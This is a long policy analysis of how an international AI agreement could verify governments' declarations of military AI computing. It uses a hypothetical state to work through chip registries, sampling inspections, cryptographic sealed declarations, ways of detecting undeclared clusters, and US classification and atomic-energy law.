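Baker (2023) described how a full system of chip accounts might work, stressing that it was an illustration and not a policy proposal. Each state would tell an international organization the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and would also report the machines that make them. Inspectors would pick identifiers from the list and ask the operator to produce those chips, to find any that had gone missing. They would also look up chips from the server room in the list to find any that were undeclared. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would introduce such a system in phases, starting with unique identifiers and a registry, then adding chain-of-custody records and random audits.

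Inspectors don't need to look at all 180,000 chips. Suppose a fraction f of the entries is false, meaning that the chip is not where the list puts it. A single random check finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − f, and n checks in a row all find nothing wrong with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one false entry is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the entries are false and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. For Tavia, 1% means 1,800 missing chips.

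The length of the list makes no difference to this result, but 1% of a longer list is more chips. Baker's version of the formula starts from the number of missing chips that would be serious, M, out of a total of N. For one round of inspections and a detection probability p, the number of checks is

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

In a state with ten times as many chips as Tavia, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of detecting 1,800 missing chips. Baker also considered an extreme case in which the world has 2.5 billion chips and a violation needs 10,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. If the violation needed 100,000 chips, they would have to examine 58,000 a year. For comparison, Baker estimates that the International Atomic Energy Agency examines about 140,000 items a year in its inventories,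 and 25,000 seals.

These checks test only the accuracy of the list, and all 300 could succeed while Tavia hid an eleventh site that it never listed.

Inspectors must also be able to check the classified sites, because otherwise Tavia could put every false entry there. These sites hold 30% of Tavia's computing power but only a sixth of its chips, because the army and the intelligence agency got the new ones. A random sample of 300 serial numbers would include about 50 from the classified sites. If Tavia had removed 300 of the chips there (1%), inspectors would catch it with those 50 checks only about 40% of the time. Inspectors who care most about the military sites should draw a separate sample for them.

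The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false entry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a recent American indictment that casts doubt on this. Prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people who show them around, examine the stickers for tampering and test whether the equipment works. A government could probably make better fakes than smugglers can. If half of Tavia's fakes passed inspection, 300 checks would catch a 1% shortfall about 78% of the time instead of 95%.

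Serial numbers also allow some checks that don't require inspectors to enter the building. Inspectors can ask the owner, at short notice, to send back particular chips, a method that Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective. They could name 50 chips at Tavia's intelligence agency and examine them in a neutral room the next day. Another method is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server at a known location, since a quick reply means the chip can't be far away. This would suit the weather service, but not a secret network with no outside connection.

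Hosts have objected to identifiers before. In *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, DeLand, Glaser and colleagues expect that states may refuse to attach tags to nuclear warheads because they worry about safety and intrusiveness. The design they revisit keeps the tag separate from the warhead. In a computing version, Tavia might receive one tag for each server it declares and have to show a tag for every server inspectors find. Nobody would have to touch the machines or record which server was which, but the tags would not show where a particular chip came from.

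That history can itself be sensitive. A serial number lets the manufacturer look up the first buyer, so a state that listed smuggled chips would expose its suppliers. A rival could also compare successive lists to see which models each agency gets first and how fast it wears them out. The paperwork is a smaller problem, because large data centers already keep databases of their equipment. The United States requires some foreign data centers that buy American chips under a special authorization to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Inspections would also take little computing out of service. If each check shut down 100 chips for a day, as Baker assumes, 300 checks a year would use less than 0.05% of Tavia's computing time.

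Baker and colleagues consider a registry of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary. They focus mainly on compute accounting, in which inspectors try to match all large-scale computing to a declared and permitted use. A list of sites may be enough for this, since inspectors mainly need to know how much capacity is in each building and where to install power meters and other sensors, which a national total would not show.

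Compute accounting is less precise than counting chips. Tavia's 250,000 H100-equivalents provide 540 million H100-hours in 90 days. A training run at the level Scher and colleagues would prohibit takes about 280,000 H100-hours, by their figures. If sensors and declared workloads left just 1% of Tavia's computing time unexplained, that would be enough for 19 such runs. The method works better for the activity Baker and colleagues consider, which uses thousands of chips for months. A project with 5,000 H100-equivalents would use 2% of Tavia's capacity for the whole period, so it would be easier to notice.

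### Where to set the threshold

Tavia also has a few AI chips in university offices and police laboratories. Whether it must list them depends on the threshold, which Scher and colleagues set at 16 H100-equivalents based on how long a cluster of that size would take to train a model. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. They assume training uses half of this capacity, so 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. The cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft requires inspectors' approval, and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

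An owner of 16 undeclared chips could therefore pass the first limit in about a week, but passing the second would take much longer. The second limit soon stops giving protection as the thresholds rise. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in 12 days.

If the threshold were 10,000 H100-equivalents, Tavia could leave out sites 6, 7 and 10. Together they have only 9% of its computing power, so a declaration meant for reassurance might not need them. But one of them, the air force's leased hall, has 5,000 H100-equivalents and could complete a prohibited run in under two and a half days. The threshold therefore has to depend on the rule that the declaration supports. An agreement without any limit on training could set it much higher.

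Owners may also split up their chips to stay below any threshold. Tavia could divide the leased hall's 2,000 chips into 334 groups of at most six chips, or 15 H100-equivalents, and declare none of them. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids owners to network such groups or rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring, but enforcing this would require finding the groups first. Baker and colleagues point out that a state could also combine a small undeclared cluster with a small undeclared use of its declared clusters. They suggest a safety margin, for example setting each threshold at half the level that would cause concern, so that two violations just below the thresholds do not add up to a serious one.

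Better algorithms also make small clusters more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold of 16 would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after two years to give the same protection. This is one reason they want to restrict research as well as training. Baker and colleagues doubt that rules can hold back a given capability forever, and see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while defenses catch up.

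### Replacement, chip types, leases and vehicles

A list of chips goes out of date faster than a list of missiles. Suppose Tavia replaces its 180,000 chips every four years, installing about 45,000 a year, or 123 a day. Just before a quarterly update, about 11,000 entries, or 6%, would describe chips that were no longer there. Of 300 random checks, about 18 would fail even if Tavia was honest, and inspectors could not easily distinguish 1,800 deliberately missing chips from these outdated entries. The sampling formula is useful only if Tavia logs each change as it happens and closes the log before inspectors say which chips they want to check. Baker adds that sites could be required to keep chips for a minimum period, so that an operator can't always say that the requested chip left yesterday.

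Mixed chip types are mainly a problem for totals. Tavia's older chips have no 8-bit mode, so under Epoch AI's conversion each counts as a quarter of an H100 instead of half, and Tavia's total falls from 250,000 to 240,000. If Tavia also declared how many chips of each model it had, anyone could redo the conversion.

Baker and colleagues propose that both owners and users declare chips. At site 10, the cloud company and the air force would then each list the same 2,000 leased chips, so the agreement needs separate columns for owned and used chips to avoid counting them twice in the national total. The two entries could be checked against each other, although the company's entry would reveal the air force's use of the chips if it named the customer. Short leases are harder to see. An agency could rent 20,000 H100s for two weeks between two quarterly dates and complete about 24 runs at the draft's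 prohibited level without appearing as their user on either date's list. States could declare their highest use during the quarter instead of their use on the last day. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing cloud companies provide to each customer, which would also help.

Chips in weapons should probably stay off the list unless they are unusually powerful. Listing the serial numbers of the processors in Tavia's drones would effectively list the drones themselves, revealing a good deal about Tavia's army but very little about its capacity to train AI. The exemption should end when someone takes the chips out, since a warehouse of spare processors could become a cluster. A truck carrying three eight-chip H100 servers would have to be declared because its 24 chips exceed the threshold of 16, but it has no fixed address. Tavia could declare the truck's home base without reporting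 where it drives, as the START treaties allowed for truck-mounted missiles.

### Ranges, regions, delays and restricted access

One compromise between the three levels would be for Tavia to declare ranges, such as a total of 200,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents and sites of 10,000 to 50,000. Rivals would learn the rough scale but would not see every expansion. However, the weather service could grow from 12,000 H100-equivalents to 50,000 without changing its declaration, so ranges can't support a limit unless they are much narrower than the amount of computing that matters.

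Regional totals give exact figures but only approximate locations. If Tavia declared 85,000 H100-equivalents for its northern region, inspectors could choose that region, ask to see everything in it, and check the total against the actual buildings, which a national total never allows. How much secrecy this preserves depends on how sites are spread across regions. If the intelligence agency's site were the only one in the east, the eastern total would reveal its exact size and much of its location.

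Handing over its list a year late, which Tavia might prefer, would protect the locations of its data centers only until the list came out. A delay would work for a troop movement, which is over by the time anyone reads about it, but a data center stays where it is. The delay would also protect the capacity figures, which go out of date anyway, but it would leave inspectors with a list too old to check.

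A more promising compromise is to give the full list to international inspectors and let other governments see only the total and the inspectors' conclusions. The inspectors could still check serial numbers, but rival militaries would not receive the sites' coordinates. Other states would have to trust the inspectors' competence and their ability to keep spies out, and the United States and China would probably both want to see the data for themselves. Baker and colleagues describe computers that both sides secure together and that can take in a lot of information but output only brief answers. Tavia could store its register on such a computer, and a rival could use it to learn only whether a particular building was listed.

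### Sealed declarations

Tavia can also commit to a complete list without showing it to anyone. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences suggested in 2005 that cryptography could help with sensitive declarations. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) applies the idea to warheads and notes that most states were still reluctant to declare a baseline. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) develops a version for North Korea, which would not want to give the United States a list of targets at the start of negotiations.

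Their scheme relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, for example 256 bits. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody should be able to work back from the string to the text, or find two texts with the same string. Applied to Tavia, the scheme would go as follows:

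1. Tavia writes an entry for each site with its location, capacity and serial numbers. It adds a long random number of its own, so that nobody can find the entry by guessing, and a random number from the other party, which proves that it wrote the entry after receiving that number.
2. It lays a grid over its map and makes an entry for every point, including the empty ones. Philippe and colleagues' grid for North Korea has 151,200 points, about a mile apart. From the outside, entries with and without a site look alike, so nobody can count the sites.
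3. It hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single string is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. With a grid of that size it has 18 levels.
4. It gives the other party the final string, which fits on a slip of paper and commits Tavia to the whole list.
5. When the time comes to open site 1, Tavia hands over that entry and the 18 neighboring hashes on the path to the top. The other party repeats the calculation. If the result matches the string on the slip, the entry was in the original list and Tavia has not changed it. The other nine sites remain sealed.

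Tavia can also open an entry in stages. It might first reveal that site 8 exists, then, just before the inspection, reveal how many chips it holds. Once inspectors have the site's serial numbers, they can apply the sampling formula to them.

The scheme also helps when the other party suspects a building. That party names the coordinates, and Tavia opens only that entry. If the entry lists a site, inspectors can check it later. If the entry is empty, Tavia has to let them in right away to show that nothing prohibited is happening there. Each grid point has exactly one entry, so Tavia can't prepare two versions and choose between them later. Philippe and colleagues argue that this gives a state a reason to submit a complete list from the beginning. However, a rival could use these questions to look for secret sites, because each answer about a real site confirms that it exists. An agreement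 would probably have to limit the number of questions each year.

If Tavia chose the order in which to open its sites, it would naturally start with the seven that everyone knows about, and might never get to the others if relations worsened. Philippe and colleagues say that confidence would grow faster if the other party could pick sites at random. But if one of Tavia's ten entries were false, opening three at random would have only a 30% chance of finding it. With so few sites, most of the assurance comes from eventually opening all of them.

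UNIDIR (2025) describes how a state could use a similar method without a treaty partner. The state would promise to keep some of its missile silos empty, then use a public random-number generator to choose which of them to open for satellites to photograph. Random selection would also work for chips, but satellite images can't show whether a server rack is empty.

Other states can't read a sealed declaration, so it offers them little reassurance until Tavia opens some entries. Tavia could publish its total alongside the sealed list, but they couldn't tell whether the two matched. Newer cryptography may solve this. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines sealed entries with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Tavia could use such a proof to show that its sealed entries add up to exactly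 250,000 H100-equivalents, or to less than an agreed cap. The proof would cover only what Tavia wrote in the entries, so inspectors would still have to check whether the chips were there.

A sealed list must also stay secure for a very long time. Capacity figures lose their value within a few years, but a military data center may stay at the same address for decades. Philippe and colleagues consider two kinds of attack. If someone found a way to make two texts with the same hash, Tavia could swap a false entry for the real one. Researchers have already produced two different documents with the same hash using an older function, SHA-1, years after experts first expected it. If someone learned to work backward from a hash, a rival might read the sealed entries. As of 2019, nobody had done this with the functions the US standards agency recommends.

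Each party could propose a hash function that it trusts, and Tavia could combine them so that the list stays safe as long as one of them remains secure. If doubts about the functions arose later, Tavia could seal the list again with newer ones. This would keep Tavia from changing its entries, but it would not restore secrecy, because the other party would still have the old string and every hash it had received. Long random numbers in the entries reduce that danger, since many different texts would then fit the same hash. Tavia would have to keep those numbers secret for as long as it wanted its sites to stay secret, and it would also have to avoid losing them, because it could not open the list without them.

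## How omissions from a declaration could be found

Inspectors could check every chip on Tavia's list and still not know whether Tavia has an eleventh site. The list gives them an address and a chip count to check for each declared site, but neither for a site that was left off. If the undeclared site belongs to the government, the government under suspicion also controls the gate, the staff and the records.

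Baker and colleagues point out that a set of checks is only about as good as its weakest part, because a government that wants to cheat will choose the method others are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing missing chips at a declared site but only a 10% chance of finding a secret one. A government that wants to cheat and knows these odds will build the secret site, so its chance of being caught is about 10%.

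### Iraq and the gap in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have done much better at checking declared sites than at finding undeclared ones. Baker found no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities while those safeguards were in force, without the agency noticing.

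Iraq's secret program operated in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Other governments learned how close Iraq had come to a weapon only after a US-led coalition defeated it in 1991. Baker collects several explanations for why negotiators left this gap. They expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them, they thought most states could not build everything a weapon requires, and they considered far-reaching access for inspectors politically unacceptable. Negotiators of an AI agreement could easily make the same assumption about intelligence agencies.

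After 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency began using powers it already had, such as taking samples to look for traces of nuclear material. It also negotiated a stronger type of agreement, the Additional Protocol, which requires states that adopt it to declare more, including uranium mines and centrifuge factories, and to let inspectors into almost any location, usually at 24 hours' notice. The older agreements allowed "special inspections" of suspected sites, but the agency rarely requested one without credible evidence of a violation. It did not request one even after Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria.

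The stronger rules have had no known major failure, but they have hardly been tested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons program with a protocol in force, and inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three sites there. Many states have never adopted a protocol. Even among the 132 states that had both agreements in force in 2021, the agency was still evaluating 60 for undeclared material or activities.

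An AI inspectorate would lack one of the best tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which can detect the particles that uranium enrichment scatters. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. The inspectorate would also depend heavily on intelligence gathered by others. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers from the UN Security Council. The IAEA's routine work was not the main reason for any of these investigations.

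### Buildings, cooling and electricity

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts methods by whether they need the suspected state's consent, which matters a great deal for a military site. Satellites can be used without it. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute their limit for satellite detection, about 10 megawatts or 10,000 H100-equivalents, to cooling equipment. A facility of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so the building would look unusual. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

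Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence for the exact limit is thin. It comes from a single open analysis, in which a program for recognizing data centers found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could be well under 10, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. The results also apply only to buildings that nobody is trying to hide. If a government is trying to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

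Companies also leave clues in building permits, regulatory filings and press releases. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses filings and satellite images to estimate that one commercial data center in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. Even with these clues, Epoch AI expects to miss some obscure sites and warns that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing (404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). An army doesn't have to publish permits for its bases, and it can keep foreign aircraft, which would get a closer look than satellites, out of its airspace.

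The US-Soviet treaties banned deliberate concealment from satellites, such as putting nets over mobile missiles. An AI agreement could copy this rule, but it would be harder to apply because data center equipment is indoors anyway. Data centers are costly to conceal, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, but a military may still hide its computing for fear of attacks like those on data centers in the Gulf in 2026. Finding a hidden site would therefore be weak evidence of what the government was doing there.

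Electricity use is a weaker clue. Data centers draw a high, steady load, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. To use this method, outsiders need the utility's records. Although a government can order a utility to hand over a company's records, it can also order the utility to withhold those of an army base, and some bases generate their own power.

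### Production and sales records

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centers, mainly because few companies make the chips and covert buildings may be hard to find. The case is even stronger when the suspect is a government, because much of the evidence is abroad, mainly at TSMC in Taiwan. A defense ministry can classify its own purchase orders but not a foreign manufacturer's production records. If a country has received far more chips than it declares, the difference roughly measures what may be missing from the declaration, though it doesn't show where the chips are.

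Tracking would also make the search for hidden sites easier over time. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip goes to a monitored facility, a secret cluster can contain only chips that its owner acquired before the agreement. Inspectors would then need only one thorough search, and the hidden chips would become less useful compared with newer ones.

But sales records may not show where chips go after the first sale. Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported from Nvidia. The difference would be enough for a cluster well above the satellite limit. A government could also acquire chips from companies on its own territory without creating any new foreign record. Those chips would still count toward the national total, so either the companies would have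 to keep declaring chips they no longer had or the declared chips would fall short of that total.

Foreign records would not help find undeclared chips that a state made itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that a new US policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million Nvidia H200 chips. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, which puts expected Chinese production below 500,000. But 2% of 500,000 chips would be enough for a cluster of 10,000, and the only complete production records would be in China.

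Inspectors would have to be at the factories to check domestic production. Baker suggests monitoring the materials that chip plants buy and everything that leaves the plants. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar at three missile assembly plants, where teams of 30 monitors lived nearby and inspected large outgoing objects without entering the plant. New START dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. It might be more useful for chips, which are much harder than missiles to find once they leave the factory.

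Records of other equipment purchases can also expose a false explanation. Syria told nuclear inspectors that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite for hospital radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration. Inspectors could similarly ask a defense ministry where it installed cooling equipment for a large data center and compare the answer with the supplier's documents.

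### Spies, insiders and inspections

Foreign intelligence agencies already watch armed forces closely, so they may notice a military project they would miss at a small company. But armed forces are much better than companies at keeping secrets. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI research to be harder to detect than past nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programs, because the only bulky things it needs are chips and data centers. Agencies could also look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, but a military project can use serving personnel and chips it already owns. Even a correct tip may not persuade other countries, since the accused government can call it disinformation.

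Whistleblowers could reveal who uses a building and how many chips are inside, which satellites can't. Scher bases this idea on an American program for reporting financial fraud, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties the government collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. That program works because the government wants the information and protects the people who provide it. But a government running a secret cluster could prosecute and imprison a soldier who told foreign inspectors about it. Scher therefore suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

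Scher also proposes that leaders publicly declare that taking part in a secret project is a serious offense, even on a superior's orders. In 1973, CIA Director James Schlesinger similarly ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such an order could help against a rogue unit but would do little against a project that the leaders themselves had approved.

According to Baker and colleagues, the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers an operation spread over tens of thousands of small sites. Technicians would have to visit all of them, and nobody could guarantee that every technician would stay silent. A government could hide a single hall on a military base, with a few dozen carefully vetted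 staff, at much less risk of a leak.

Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but if that country is the suspect, its own representative would be present. Lie detectors are unlikely to solve the problem because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, even though the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for their own staff.

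Inspecting a suspected site is the most direct way to settle an accusation, but inspectors need to know where to go, and the host has to let them in. No state has yet used its right to demand a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a company refuses entry, its government can send the police, but if a government refuses to open its own base, other governments can only pressure it. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, though a government may refuse access to a military site to protect an unrelated weapon. Baker and colleagues also list intermediate responses, such as asking for clarification, demanding that a cluster pause temporarily, or imposing partial penalties.

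Inspectors are more likely to find an undeclared cluster if the government has hidden it inside or beside a declared site, as Iraq did with its nuclear program. The International Atomic Energy Agency requires states to submit the designs of their declared facilities, checks the facilities against those designs during and after construction, and sometimes uses equipment to detect hidden rooms. Baker suggests doing the same at data centers. Armed forces would probably resist showing inspectors the layout of a whole base, so negotiators would have to decide how far beyond the declared building inspectors could look.

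### Whether partial detection is enough

Supporters of an agreement can reply that a fair chance of exposure may be enough to deter a government. The strength of this argument depends on how large a secret cluster must be to matter. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's account of cooling equipment with estimates by authors at MIRI in the notes to the treaty draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The training times use the chip speed and efficiency that those notes assume.

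| H100-equivalents | Visible cooling, without concealment | MIRI authors' view of finding it | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large cooling plant | Easy | About 3 hours | About 4 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | Probably relatively easy | 28 hours | About 3 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like a hospital's | Unclear | 12 days | About 32 years |
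| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | About 4 months | About 320 years |

The two assessments agree fairly well about sites that nobody is hiding. For smaller sites, however, the MIRI assessment relies on domestic authorities, which are little help when their own government is hiding the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten's more cautious view of concealed sites is therefore the better guide for government clusters.

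The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set very different limits on training. Two prohibit runs above 10^27 operations. A government would need about 32,000 H100-equivalents to finish such a run within a year. A cluster that large is more than three times the satellite detection limit, so it would run a real risk of discovery, though a well-hidden one might escape. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits runs above 10^24 operations, for which about 32 H100s would be enough. No known method would reliably find a cluster that small, so the chance of detection would do little to deter a government from breaking the stricter limit.

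Detection also has to come in time. Suppose other states have a 20% chance each year of finding a secret cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their chance of finding it within five years is about 67%, which might well deter an army from building a permanent site. But the cluster could complete a run of 10^24 operations in 28 hours, and their chance of finding it in its first week is about 0.4%.

Prohibited AI training would probably have to be detected faster than prohibited missiles have been. In the 2010s the United States accused Russia of developing a missile prohibited by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Baker notes that the accusation came about five years after development began, but Russia had apparently not finished testing the missile. Five years after the accusation, it had deployed fewer than 100. Detection was slow but probably early enough. A government could finish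 training a prohibited model within days and copy it to other computers before anyone found the original cluster.

The deterrence argument works better if the declaration is only meant to give a fair picture of each side's military computing. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have about a twentieth of the computing power at Google's Omaha site, so missing one would not greatly distort the picture of a major power, though missing 20 would. The more sites a country hides, the more likely it is that at least one will be found. If each of ten hidden sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be about 65%.

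These methods would do little to find small research projects. A study cited by Scher found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Researchers would need more chips to test whether their ideas work at a larger scale, which would make their projects easier to notice.

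Governments have had to decide before how much uncertainty to accept. In talks on a nuclear test ban in 1963, the Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers reflected political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were hard to detect from a distance.

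The MIRI paper mentions this treaty as a precedent for introducing rules in stages, for example by covering sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. It warns that staging would give states more opportunities to hide chips. A first agreement on government computing could cover only clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, where outsiders have some chance of noticing an omission. But an army could then lawfully keep any number of undeclared clusters of 9,000 each.

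## Secrecy law and ratification at home

A government that wants to declare its classified computing honestly must make the disclosure legal under its own laws. The American rules are the easiest to examine because most are public. Suppose the United States agreed to give China a list of sites with four sensitive entries: an army data center, a computing hall of the National Security Agency (NSA), the El Capitan supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and a commercial data hall that the air force secretly rents. Different laws protect these entries, and the president could set aside most of those laws without asking Congress.

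### Classification and the president's authority

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, sets the basic American rules for classifying information. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from ISOO, the government's oversight office for classification, still treated it as the governing order in August 2026. Under the order's text in the White House's *21st Century Government*, officials may classify information only if it falls into one of eight categories and they can identify the damage that unauthorized disclosure could cause. The categories include military operations, intelligence activities and cryptology, and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of installations. The location and capacity of an army data center would easily qualify.

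Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something sensitive that they do not reveal separately. They could therefore classify even a national total, since a rival could subtract the computing at open sites from it to estimate how much is at secret ones.

A president may share classified information with another government. Under the order, the president can direct an agency to give a foreign government another agency's classified information, even if the originating agency objects. The order counts international organizations as foreign governments for this purpose, so the rule would also cover an AI inspectorate. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said the president's control over such information comes mainly from the Constitution. It is a crime for an official to give classified information to a foreign agent unless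 the president or the head of the official's agency has authorized it.

The executive branch has added its own conditions through the National Disclosure Policy, which governs classified military information. Before sharing it, officials are supposed to find that the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does, and that the United States will gain at least as much as it gives away. China might well keep an American list from everyone else, but the Pentagon would worry mainly about China's own armed forces seeing it. Senior defense officials can grant exceptions, and a president can change the policy.

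A 1999 U.S. law bars the defense secretary from authorizing exchanges with the Chinese army that would create a national security risk through inappropriate exposure to certain subjects, including classified information. Because the law covers contacts between the two militaries, diplomats could probably hand over a list without breaking it. It would be harder to arrange for Chinese officers to visit a U.S. Army data center and count the chips.

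Classified information that the president shares with Beijing stays classified in the United States, so the Chinese government could know more about the U.S. list than American citizens do. The order also presumes that unauthorized disclosure of information a foreign government supplied in confidence would damage national security, which should give China some assurance about its own list.

Someone in Washington would also have to compile the American list. Some computing belongs to special access programs, which very few officials may know about, even among those with high clearances. Agency heads must brief the national security adviser on these programs on request, so the adviser's staff could more realistically compile the list than a civilian ministry could. Under some procedures for declassifying intelligence, however, Congress makes the final decision, not the president (Congressional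 Research Service, 2025).

### The NSA and intelligence sources

The NSA has had its own secrecy statute since 1959. Under the U.S. Code, no law "shall be construed to require" disclosure of the agency's functions or activities. This protects the agency from forced disclosure, for instance through a journalist's records request, but does not stop the government from choosing to disclose the computing hall.

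If a treaty required the United States to declare "all" covered clusters, the NSA's lawyers could argue that the 1959 law still exempts theirs. American courts first try to read a treaty and a statute as consistent, and if the two conflict, they generally apply the later one. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming the 1959 provision in the law that implements the treaty. It would need to do the same for a similar provision that protects the Central Intelligence Agency.

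The National Security Act separately requires the director of national intelligence to protect intelligence sources and methods from unauthorized disclosure. A count of chips is not obviously a source or a method, although a rival might infer from the size of a code-breaking cluster which codes are at risk. The duty covers only unauthorized disclosure, which leaves room for the president to approve a declaration. If the declaration went to a United Nations body, another provision would require the president either to certify that procedures exist to protect intelligence or to waive that requirement in writing.

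### Data from the nuclear weapons laboratories

The president has less freedom with nuclear secrets. The Atomic Energy Act protects "Restricted Data", which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of material for them, and the use of such material to produce energy. This information is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it. Executive Order 13526 does not override the act.

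El Capitan's entry on the list would probably not contain Restricted Data, since the laboratory has already published the machine's location and chip type. Showing other states what the machine does would be harder, because simulation code, input files or detailed job records could reveal how a weapon works. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine training data under supervision, which would be legally much harder at Livermore than counting processors. The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* also requires the Energy Department to check documents containing national security information for Restricted Data before it releases them.

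The U.S. Code prohibits exchanging Restricted Data with other nations except in listed cases, to which Congress added treaty verification in 1994. The Code also requires the president to determine that sharing the data would promote the security of both countries and would not create an unreasonable risk. The two governments then need a formal cooperation agreement. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Statutory Legislative Procedures*, the president must submit that agreement to Congress for 60 days of continuous session, during which four committees consider it.

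Congress gets time to review the agreement and information about it, but can block it only by enacting a joint resolution. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents would normally need two-thirds of each house.

This exception fits a bilateral treaty much better than the AI agreements researchers have proposed. It allows the government to give Restricted Data to "another nation" and does not mention an international agency, so sharing it with an AI inspectorate would probably require a new law. Lawyers could also dispute whether "a treaty" includes an agreement that both houses approved by ordinary majorities, and the term almost certainly excludes a political commitment.

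Under the U.S. Code, the IAEA may not inspect a nuclear weapons laboratory until the energy secretary certifies to Congress that the visit will reveal no Restricted Data. An older version of the Code lists these laboratories as Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. The rule applies only to the IAEA, but Congress would probably want the same certification before AI inspectors entered Livermore.

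### Exclusions in earlier agreements

The United States kept START data classified at home while sending it to Moscow. Under START I, some notifications could become public after three months, according to the State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol*. A government could publish the missile-test signals it had supplied, but not those it had received unless the parties agreed (the State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*).

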